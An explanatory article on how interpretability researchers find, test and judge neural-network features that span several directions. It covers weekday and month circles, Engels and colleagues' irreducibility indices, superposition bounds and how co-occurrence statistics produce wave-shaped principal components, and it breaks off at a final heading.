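# Features that span several directions in neural networks: how they are found, tested and judged

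## What does it mean for a feature to occupy several directions at once?

In a neural network, a multi-dimensional feature is a property of the input that the network represents with two or more numbers that have a clear meaning only in combination. The concept comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Much of that work has looked for simpler features, each represented by one number, such as how strongly a passage reads as French or whether a sentence is a question. Some concepts take more than one number. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and at least one represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve in six dimensions.

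### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network holds a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in research, each list has 768 numbers, so one can treat an activation as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. In transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer reads from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its output to it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual places in the list, so the 400th number, for example, need not mean anything by itself.

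Researchers therefore look at directions, which are lines through activation space. An activation's value along a direction is a single number, found by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results. Several independent directions span a subspace whose dimension equals the number of directions. For example, two independent directions span a plane, and an activation's position in that plane is a pair of numbers.

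Researchers have three common ways to find directions that matter. A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, trained to predict a known property from activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels, finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the data vary along each. Researchers often plot the data along the top two or three. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries, called dictionary elements, than the activation has dimensions.

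That surplus reflects the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The features interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if at most k out of m features are active on any input, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all m and to read each one with a linear probe. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

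A network may not use a direction that a probe can read. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the literature often confuses being readable with being used. Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by intervening on its activations. Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input to see whether the output changes. Steering alters an activation to move the output in a chosen way, most simply by adding a multiple of one direction. For example, researchers can get a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones.

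### Two claims under one name

Most of these tools lean on the linear representation hypothesis. The phrase spread after a 2022 paper on superposition by Nelson Elhage and colleagues; Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In its usual form the hypothesis describes an activation h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed direction for one concept. Each x is a single number for how strongly that concept is present, and nearly all of the x's are zero on any given input.

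Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims in this. One is that every concept has a single dimension, so that one x and one w are enough for it. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts. Their paper disputes only the claim about dimension, and one can drop it without touching the sum. Some terms then consist of a pair of numbers and a plane, or of more numbers and a larger subspace. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write the result as

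h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ

where the first sum runs over ordinary concepts, each a strength aⱼ times a direction cⱼ, and each pᵣ in the second is a point on some curve or surface of its own.

A single good counterexample refutes the strong version of the original hypothesis, that all features lie along single directions, but no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some do. Lee and colleagues conclude that the general question of whether the hypothesis is true has no definite content, and that a testable claim has to name one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of inputs. Their best illustration is a small network that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while linear probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent.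 A feature that seems to need something more complicated than a direction may therefore just be wrongly described.

### "Linear" and "one-dimensional"

At first, people took counterexamples such as the circle of weekdays as evidence that representations are not linear. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, conceded in a note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that Anthropic's earlier definition had confused being one-dimensional with being linear in the mathematical sense. For Olah, a feature is linear if it combines with other features by addition and grows stronger by scaling, so that twice the vector means the same thing at twice the intensity. A circle in a plane can meet both conditions without being one-dimensional.

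Numbers make this easier to see. Put the seven weekdays at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −154.3° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −102.9° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
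| Sunday | −51.4° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so that number alone can't distinguish them. Wednesday and Saturday also share a first coordinate, as do Thursday and Friday. The pair of coordinates is different for every day. The second coordinate alone gives seven different values, but their order isn't useful, since Monday's nearest neighbours are Thursday and Friday. PCA can't find a better axis, because these seven points vary equally along every direction in the plane. The "first" principal component could come out at any angle, and in real data small irregularities would decide it.

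Along the direction from the centre of the circle to Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1.00, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days fall below zero, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects Tuesday perfectly. For this reason, Olah thinks most of the evidence from probes still holds. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre with a fixed meaning, and anyone interested in only that meaning can treat the ray as an ordinary one-dimensional feature. A successful probe for Tuesday is therefore no evidence that the concept of weekday is one-dimensional.

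Steering by a fixed vector works less well. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Tuesday gives (0.25, 1.56), but Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). The new point lies well outside the circle, at an angle between Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving one day later is a rotation here, so adding the same vector to every day cannot reproduce it.

The network can still add the weekday's two numbers to the rest of the activation, as it would any other feature, if the plane is nearly perpendicular to the directions for French or for questions. Olah considered also requiring that a linear function be able to recover a feature's intensity, but left the question open. This would be a substantive extra requirement. Garg and colleagues show that reading features linearly takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k, the number of features active at once.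 If features are stored linearly but read with a nonlinear decoder, the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

Not everyone has adopted this usage. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, notes that "linear" has several principled definitions and keeps the word for the older picture, in which a concept is a direction and its intensity is a length. "One-dimensional" is the safer term for a feature with a single direction.

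Olah partly accepts the fair objection that any multi-dimensional feature can probably be described as a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. The two coordinates in the table are such a set. Olah argues that continuity would favour describing them as one feature. For example, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for one feature with a range of values. Engels and colleagues instead test statistically whether any rotation of the axes splits the feature into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They found weekday circles in GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B, and traced the circles' use in weekday arithmetic.

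### Several components, three situations

An analysis of "several components at once" can concern quite different things, and a scatter plot may not reveal which.

The several directions may represent separate features that someone happens to study together. Latitude and longitude are the standard example. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to judge the relative position of pairs of large US cities, such as whether Seattle lies north-west of Denver. Two linear probes then recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training data, with an R² of 0.98 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, with 1 as the maximum). Plotted against each other, the two coordinates form a map of the United States. The network relies on these directions. It answered 98 per cent of questions correctly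 when intact, 93 per cent with only those two directions left in place, and 22 per cent without them. Unlike the first coordinate of the weekday circle, each direction has a meaning of its own, since one can ask how far north Denver is without knowing its longitude.

A single feature may also fill a flat subspace. For example, a plane could represent colour, with grey at the centre, hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre. Activations could land anywhere in the disc, and every point would be a different colour. But filling the plane is not enough to make one feature, because a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud fills it too, and Engels and colleagues observe that the axes of such a cloud can always be rotated so that its coordinates are independent.

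Or the feature may lie on a curve inside the subspace, as the weekdays do. At a fixed strength, the days occupy only the rim of the disc, and the centre corresponds to no day. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that every feature has a magnitude as well as a value, so the full set of activations for a curve includes all its scaled copies, down to zero. Weekdays at every strength would therefore fill the disc, as colours do. But distance from the centre represents a second property of the colour in the colour disc, and only how strongly a day is present in the weekday disc.

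Mackey and colleagues use the geometry of curves to separate the two kinds of term in their formula. When a one-dimensional feature gets slightly stronger, the activation moves along the line it is already on, whereas a point moving around a circle moves at right angles to its radius. Keeping only the part of an activation that lies along the directions in which it can move locally (its tangent space) should therefore preserve the one-dimensional features and remove the circles. They tested this on a small network that used two circles to add numbers modulo 53 and also reproduced a short list of unrelated values. With the tangent part alone, the network could still reproduce the values but could only guess at the addition, and with the remainder alone, the reverse was true. The circles in this network were nearly perfect and fixed in size. If a feature also varies in strength, the activation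 can move outward as well, and the separation should be less clean.

A ring in a plot can come from one feature that spans several directions or from several separate features. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress records of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Each of the twelve month names was a separate present-or-absent input, but their learned directions still formed a ring, because January appears more often with December and February than with August.

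### Intrinsic dimension

A shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying on it. For a circle this is 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distinguishes this from the embedding dimension, which is that of the smallest flat space containing the shape, and the ambient dimension, which is that of the whole activation. For an ideal weekday circle in GPT-2 small, the three would be 1, 2 and 768. The paper also shows how ReLU, a common network operation that sets negative coordinates to zero, can raise the embedding dimension. If three points on a straight line are expressed in new coordinates and passed through ReLU, the line can bend, and the points then need a plane to contain them.

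A feature's intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the dimension of the subspace it occupies. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, keeps track of the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variation, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve. The count is a single quantity, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but the subspace has dimension 6. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can score highly even when the curve bends a good deal, because it only needs one direction along which the activations change almost in proportion to the count.

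PCA therefore gives the wrong count of the quantities a network represents. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that methods based on flat projections estimate intrinsic dimension poorly when the data are curved, and that newer methods use each point's nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius around a point finds about twice as many neighbours on a curve and about four times as many on a surface, so the rate of increase indicates the dimension.

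The extra dimensions may still be useful. Neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel as vectors, so a model that has to distinguish them may benefit from bending the curve more than its topology requires. Olah warns against finding a clean shape in the first few principal components and dismissing the rest as noise, because the remaining components may keep nearby values apart.

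## How can a multi-dimensional feature be told apart from several separate ones?

Two separate features, such as latitude and longitude, can span a plane, so finding an informative plane does not by itself show that a network has a multi-dimensional feature. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Engels and colleagues proposed a statistical criterion for deciding when several coordinates form a single feature.

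They treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. The weekday feature, for example, assigns two coordinates to each mention of a day and nothing to the word "banana". Inputs on which a feature is inactive play no part in the test. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes divides the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

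- The groups are statistically independent, so that knowing a gives no information about b. In symbols, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable.
- On some share of the inputs b is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere. Engels and colleagues call such a feature a mixture, because it combines parts that do not occur together.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. The test has to search over rotations because the axes used to measure a plane are arbitrary, and two independent properties can look dependent when measured along the wrong axes.

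Statisticians already used the word "irreducible" in nearly the same sense. Independent subspace analysis splits data into groups of coordinates that are independent of one another, and a group is irreducible if it cannot be split further. In *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, Gutch and Theis (2007) sketched a proof that only one split into irreducible groups exists. Gaussian data are the usual exception, since a round cloud splits equally well at any angle. In theory, then, two researchers who look for independent parts in the same data should find the same ones, though the result does not cover mixtures.

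### A cloud, a set of categories and a circle

A Gaussian cloud is separable even when it is stretched and tilted, because its coordinates are independent when measured along its long and short axes.

Suppose a network represents dog breeds with one axis per breed, where the breed in the text has the value 1 and all the others have 0 (a one-hot encoding). If ten breeds are equally common, the poodle coordinate is zero on nine-tenths of the inputs. With that coordinate as b, the feature is a mixture. Repeating the step for the other breeds splits the feature into ten on-off features, so there is no reason to study them as a block.

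Rotating the axes cannot make the two coordinates of a circle independent. When one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be zero, and this holds for any choice of axes because a circle looks the same from every angle. A circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line crosses it at two points at most and so cannot contain a substantial share of points spread evenly around it.

That last argument applies only to a continuous circle, but a week has only seven days. The days that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 small sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. If the heptagon were perfect, a line through Tuesday and Sunday would contain two-sevenths of it, which would make it a mixture under the literal definition. Different mentions of the same day scatter a little, so they don't fall exactly on a line, but a definition that depends on such scatter is too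 brittle to apply as it stands.

### Two measures of degree

Real data can also violate the independence condition. Even latitude and longitude fail it slightly. At Boston's longitude, the mainland United States consists only of New England, so an American city's longitude gives some information about its latitude. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced each condition with an index.

The separability index is the least mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

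S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information I measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. It is zero when a and b are independent, so a low S means the feature nearly splits in two. For a feature in a plane, Engels and colleagues rescale the points and try 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and calculate I from the share of points in each cell.

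Seven equally common weekdays arranged in a perfect heptagon score high. At most angles, either coordinate alone identifies the day, so the mutual information between the coordinates is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. At the angle used in the table of weekday coordinates above, three pairs of days share a first coordinate, and the mutual information falls to 1.95 bits, the lowest value at any angle.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band:

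M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ), over all directions v and offsets c

Here v sets the direction across the band and c sets its position. The square root is the typical size of v · f + c, so the band's width scales with the spread of the data. Without it, one could shrink v until every point counted as close to zero. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and search for the best band by gradient descent. A high M means one of the feature's directions is often unused. Sheridan Feucht's *Notes on Geometry Papers* describes a plane in which 60 per cent of tokens lie mostly along one axis and 40 per cent mostly along the other. A band along the first axis contains the 60 per cent, so the index is about 0.60.

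With ε at 0.1, the fullest band contains about 8 per cent of a Gaussian cloud and 90 per cent of the ten dog breeds. For an evenly filled circle, the fullest band lies just inside the rim and contains about 22 per cent of the points. For the perfect heptagon, it contains two of the seven days, or 29 per cent.

An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M, but Engels and colleagues set no cut-off for either. In their tests on synthetic shapes, they judge a cloud with 17.84 per cent of its points in the band unlikely to be a mixture, and one with 25.90 per cent likely to be one. An ideal circle falls between these figures, and an ideal week would wrongly count as a likely mixture. They also describe a mutual information of 0.37 bits as medium in one place and anything under 0.5 bits as small in another. The indices are therefore more useful for comparing features than for deciding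 whether a single feature is irreducible.

### The ranking of GPT-2's clusters

Engels and colleagues used the two indices to rank features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They first grouped the roughly 25,000 dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its elements alone, ran PCA on the result and measured both indices in up to four planes: components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They averaged each index over the planes and scored the cluster by S × (1 − M).

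By this score, the clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Most clusters looked reducible. *Notes on Geometry Papers* put the typical S below 0.2 and the typical M above 0.4.

Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three circles by eye after looking through about 500 clusters, so the ranking is more a check on the indices than a discovery made with them. The ranking also depends on how the two indices are combined. When the researchers sorted the clusters by each index separately and gave each cluster the better of its two positions, days came 8th and years 12th, but months dropped to 105th. Averaging over planes also adds some noise. The weekday circle appears in components 2 and 3, while component 1 mostly tracks how strongly a day is present, so the other planes show the circle from the side or not at all.

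Eight clusters scored higher than the weekday cluster, but none has as clear an explanation. Among the top clusters, those for the tokens "such" and "B" showed some grouping by the next word. These high scores may come from features that nobody has interpreted yet, or the index may give high scores to shapes with no particular meaning.

### Activations as sums of larger parts

With irreducibility defined, Engels and colleagues could restate the superposition hypothesis for features of any dimension. In their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, the activation x on an input t is

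x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + V₃f₃(t) + …

Each fᵢ(t) is the short list of numbers for one irreducible feature, and it is zero when the feature is inactive. The matrix Vᵢ maps those numbers into a subspace of the activation space. There are many more features than dimensions, but few are active at once. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small δ. If every feature has one dimension, each Vᵢ is a single direction and the definition reduces to the older hypothesis.

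The new hypothesis is stricter than the old one, although it allows more kinds of feature. It requires a circle to appear as one term, while the old hypothesis allows it to be treated as two one-dimensional features that occur together.

Engels and colleagues also proved that many multi-dimensional features can fit in the same activation space. Their construction starts from a huge set of nearly perpendicular vectors and groups them into bundles, one per feature. A bundle of two vectors spans a plane. If no two vectors in the set have a dot product above 0.01, unit vectors from different planes have a dot product of at most about 0.02. The number of bundles still grows exponentially with the dimension of the activation, but the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, so the exponent for planes is a quarter of that for single directions. If this were close to the true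 limit, a network could fit far more features by giving each one as few dimensions as possible. The upper bound in the same proof is exponentially larger, however, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

Later work often starts from the hypothesis. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume the same sum and use "feature manifold" only for a multi-dimensional feature whose values lie on a curve or surface. Mackey and colleagues call their sum of directions and curved parts the "weak linear representation hypothesis". This differs from the weak claim that some features have a single direction.

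Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, build the shape into the definition. In their additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts i that are active

where mᵢ is a point on the manifold for concept i and fᵢ is a smooth map that places the manifold in activation space. They describe each point by its position θ on the manifold:

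m(θ) = γ(θ)V + b

For an ideal circle of weekdays, θ is an angle and γ(θ) is the pair (cos θ, sin θ). V holds two perpendicular directions in activation space, and b is the centre of the circle. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, θ would still be one number, but γ(θ) would have six entries.

If every manifold is a ray, meaning a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction wᵢ, then a point on it is xᵢwᵢ, where xᵢ is the distance from the origin. The sum becomes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …, which is the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues require manifolds of finite extent, however, so strictly each ray has to stop at some maximum strength. Superposition also carries over, and arises when the dimensions of all the separate subspaces add up to more than the activation has. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, 400 circles would be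 enough for superposition, because at two dimensions each they would need 800.

This formula does not determine which parts to use. For example, the sum of a segment for latitude and a perpendicular segment for longitude is a rectangle, which is itself a two-dimensional surface, so the same activations can be described with two terms or with one. Choosing between the descriptions requires a further criterion, such as irreducibility. Bhalla and colleagues use their definition as a case they can analyse rigorously, without asserting that real networks satisfy it, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

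### Where the statistical criterion falls short

Engels and colleagues concede that their definition is purely statistical. It depends on how activations are distributed over a set of inputs, so it can wrongly split a single feature or wrongly combine separate ones. Suppose a model represents colour in a plane and uses the angle to determine hue, and the colours in the inputs happen to form a round Gaussian cloud in that plane. The cloud is separable, so the test would split colour into two features, although neither coordinate alone gives the hue.

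Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, obtained a ring of months from twelve separate inputs. If someone measured the indices on passages that each name a single month, the twelve groups of points in the ring's plane would probably look as irreducible as the months in GPT-2.

Engels and colleagues also considered a causal definition. It starts from a fixed set of prompts, such as 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and a candidate subspace. The test replaces the part of one prompt's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from another prompt. If the model then always gives the other prompt's answer, the subspace contains everything the answer depends on. The representation is multi-dimensional if the smallest subspace that passes this test has more than one dimension. They chose the statistical definition because the causal one needs a task chosen in advance,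 and they wanted to search a model without knowing what they would find. They did, however, intervene on the weekday and month circles in two larger models, so the evidence for those features does not come from the indices alone.

There is also a reasonable argument for staying with one-dimensional features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations from a large set of such features, with at most K active on any input. They prove that if the inputs contain varied enough combinations of features, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K on some inputs. The days of the week fit this trade-off. Seven rays from the centre of the circle describe them with one active feature per day. Three rays at 120 degrees to one another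 can also reach every day, but most days then need two of them. If the aim is to keep few features active at once, seven separate features are a good description.

Peng and colleagues have some evidence that such features are not just an artefact of the method. In two large models that turn texts into vectors, about 70 per cent of the features found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 elements had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 elements. But a stable feature for Tuesday could still lie on a circle, since every point on a circle defines a ray.

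A list of seven features also leaves out the most interesting fact about the weekdays, which is that they lie on the circle in order. Jake Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, points out that this order was the finding, not that the days have similar directions or share a subspace. A list of nearly perpendicular directions doesn't predict that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Treating the week as one feature at least lets the description include the order, though the irreducibility test doesn't check it. If the days were equally common, shuffling their names around the heptagon would leave both indices unchanged.

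Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B and recognised only the days of the week and the months of the year as clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, whether their clustering missed some, or whether they had failed to understand some high-scoring clusters.

Bhalla and colleagues had no such difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B, where they report curved shapes for age, temperature and colour as well as for days. They started from concepts that vary continuously, wrote sentences that differed mainly in the concept's value, and ran PCA on the activations. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Because the researchers chose the concepts, these examples cannot show what share of a model's features are multi-dimensional, but they make it less likely that calendars are a special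 case. Bhalla and colleagues also explain why the earlier search could have missed other multi-dimensional features. The dictionary elements that together span a feature's subspace may be nearly perpendicular, in which case a method that groups elements by similar direction would put them in different clusters.

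## Why do circles and waves appear in principal components, and when do they mean something?

Language models of different sizes and designs arrange the months in a loop and the years along a bent line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace both shapes to a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other, after adjusting for how common each month is, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues proved that word vectors learned from such data must consist of sine and cosine waves. But the same mathematics also produces waves from data with no cycle in them, so a curve in a PCA plot can mean much less than it seems.

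### From word counts to waves

The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and much simpler than language models. They give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur close together. Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) the overall frequency of word i. The association between the two words is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

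This is zero if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that training a model like word2vec comes close to choosing vectors whose dot products reproduce M. With enough dimensions, the layout of the twelve months therefore depends only on a 12-by-12 table of associations.

Suppose a smaller table gives each season a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of the two seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one.

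| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry going round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Its principal components come from its eigenvectors, which are patterns of four numbers, one per season, that the table only rescales. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying the spring row by it entry by entry and adding up gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The summer row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the autumn row gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the winter row gives 0 again. The result is the original pattern times 0.8, so 0.8 is its eigenvalue. The table has four such patterns:

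| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | constant |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | cosine, one cycle a year |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 | sine, one cycle a year |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | cosine, two cycles a year |

PCA begins by subtracting the average, which removes the constant pattern. To get the seasons' coordinates on the other three patterns, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the plane of the two patterns with equal eigenvalues, spring lies at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). These points are evenly spaced on a circle. The plane accounts for 1.6 of the remaining 1.8 units of variance, or 89 per cent.

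Because the eigenvalue 0.8 occurs twice, any mixture of these two patterns also has that eigenvalue, including (1, 1, −1, −1). PCA software might return (1, 0, −1, 0), which a reader could label "spring versus autumn", or (1, 1, −1, −1), which a reader could label "warmer half of the year versus colder half". Either label would describe an accident of the calculation, because neither component has a meaning of its own, as with the weekday circle. Nearly equal eigenvalues therefore suggest reading two successive components together, though two unrelated features with the same variance would also produce nearly equal eigenvalues.

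Any circulant table produces these wave shapes, but the numbers in it determine how the waves rank. The circle comes first here because adjacent seasons are more similar than opposite ones. Swapping the 0.5 and the 0.2 would lower the eigenvalue of the pair to 0.5 and raise that of the alternating pattern to 1.1. The first component would then separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

The argument works for any number of evenly spaced items. Seven weekdays give three pairs of waves, and twelve months give five pairs and one alternating pattern. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval, and Karkada and colleagues show that the amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is then proportional to

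1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, which is why a plot of the top two components shows a circle. The next components go up and down twice a year and bend the circle into a saddle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already noticed this kind of bending in Mistral 7B. The months and weekdays that look circular in the two-component plots by Engels and colleagues also weave through the third component.

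A sequence with two ends, such as the years, also gives waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. Its top two components form an open arch. Faster waves add ripples along the curve, which may help a model use fewer dimensions. For places on a map, the strongest components vary slowly across the country. A few slow waves added together can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude even though no single component is proportional to it.

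### Tests on Wikipedia and on language models

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. They excluded "May" from the PCA because its use as a verb pulled it out of place, and the months then formed the predicted loop. The curve for the years 1700 to 2020 also matched, except for kinks around the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that they are not interchangeable with neighbouring years. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but it usually got their absolute size wrong because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues. The real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

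The same shapes appeared in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. When the prompt was only the month's name, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", this distortion faded over the layers. Other irregularities came from the tokenizer. It splits numbers into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For US states, the largest component mostly marked names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The largest component in a real model can easily reflect an irregularity like this.

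To test whether the months' associations with one another cause the circle, Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months, including each month with itself, to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Leaving May aside again, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted associations.

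The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", "beach" occurs more with "August", and thousands of other words vary with the time of year to some degree. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle is so robust because deleting the months' associations with one another changes only 144 entries of the table, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words.

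This is good evidence that the circle in word vectors doesn't depend on lists of months or on sentences like "from March to May". For Gemma, however, the evidence is the match between predicted and observed shapes, since Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on altered text.

### Other reasons for a circle

The ring of months that Prieto and colleagues found in their autoencoder also came from co-occurrence, but it depended on limited space. Giving each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000. Projecting the words onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires only about 1,000, and the overlap between related words then helps the network reconstruct them. For example, the presence of "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas", but if all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly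 cancel.

The overlap disappears when the model has enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial inputs with cyclic correlations. Autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged the inputs in a circle, those with six to ten put them in opposed pairs, and those with twelve gave each input its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where Roman numerals still lay in order. Word embeddings keep the circle however many dimensions they have, because they have to reproduce the associations themselves.

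Neither account covers every circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations to copy, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles. It answered every question correctly when intact, 94 per cent when only the sine and cosine coordinates were kept, and 3 per cent when they were removed, so this circle exists because the task needs it. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches the pattern of co-occurrence. A match would suggest that the arrangement comes from the statistics of the data. This check may not settle much for weekdays in a language model, because text contains the correlations and the circle could also help the model answer questions about dates, so both explanations could be true.

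Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the number of years between two dates. They prove that if the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on that distance, then length measured along the curve in activation space is proportional to length along the concept, however the curve bends.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, estimating length along the curve from steps between nearest neighbours. The years lay in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, distances on that scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On the log scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.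 The assumption that only the interval matters is therefore an approximation. They chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, so the fit is better evidence of uneven spacing than of that exact formula. They also warn that a single false shortcut between neighbours can badly distort the estimated lengths.

### Waves without a cycle

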